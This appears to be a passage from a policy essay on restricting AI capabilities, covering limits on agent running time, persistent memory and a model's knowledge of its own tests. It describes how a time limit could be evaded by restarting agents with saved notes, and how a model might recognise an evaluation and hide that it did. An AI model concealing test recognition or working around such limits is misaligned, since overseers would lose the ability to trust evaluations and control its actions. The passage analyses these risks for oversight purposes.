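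A limit on running time would have affected very few Claude Code turns in January 2026, but longer runs are becoming a product. In September OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", agents that are always on. Mythos 5 spent more than a week on a genomics project with little human help. A time limit is easy to evade, because a short script can stop an agent every hour and start a new one with the old one's notes. To prevent that, the developer would have to limit memory too.

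Customers would miss memory more as models improve. In an Anthropic test, keeping notes during a card game improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. One company that uses Opus 5 to monitor its services said the agent raised a possible problem, found it was harmless and corrected its own notes. Leaving memory out would also achieve little, since users can save notes in a file and paste them into the next session.

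Knowledge of the model's own tests comes closest to meeting the revenue and restoration criteria. Customers hardly need it, and, as in the example of two developers, a small penalty could keep rivals from restoring it. But its removal is hard to check, because a model that recognised a test and hid this would look exactly like one that could not tell. Until researchers can detect this concealment, suppressing test recognition during the tests may be more useful than trying to remove it from the product.
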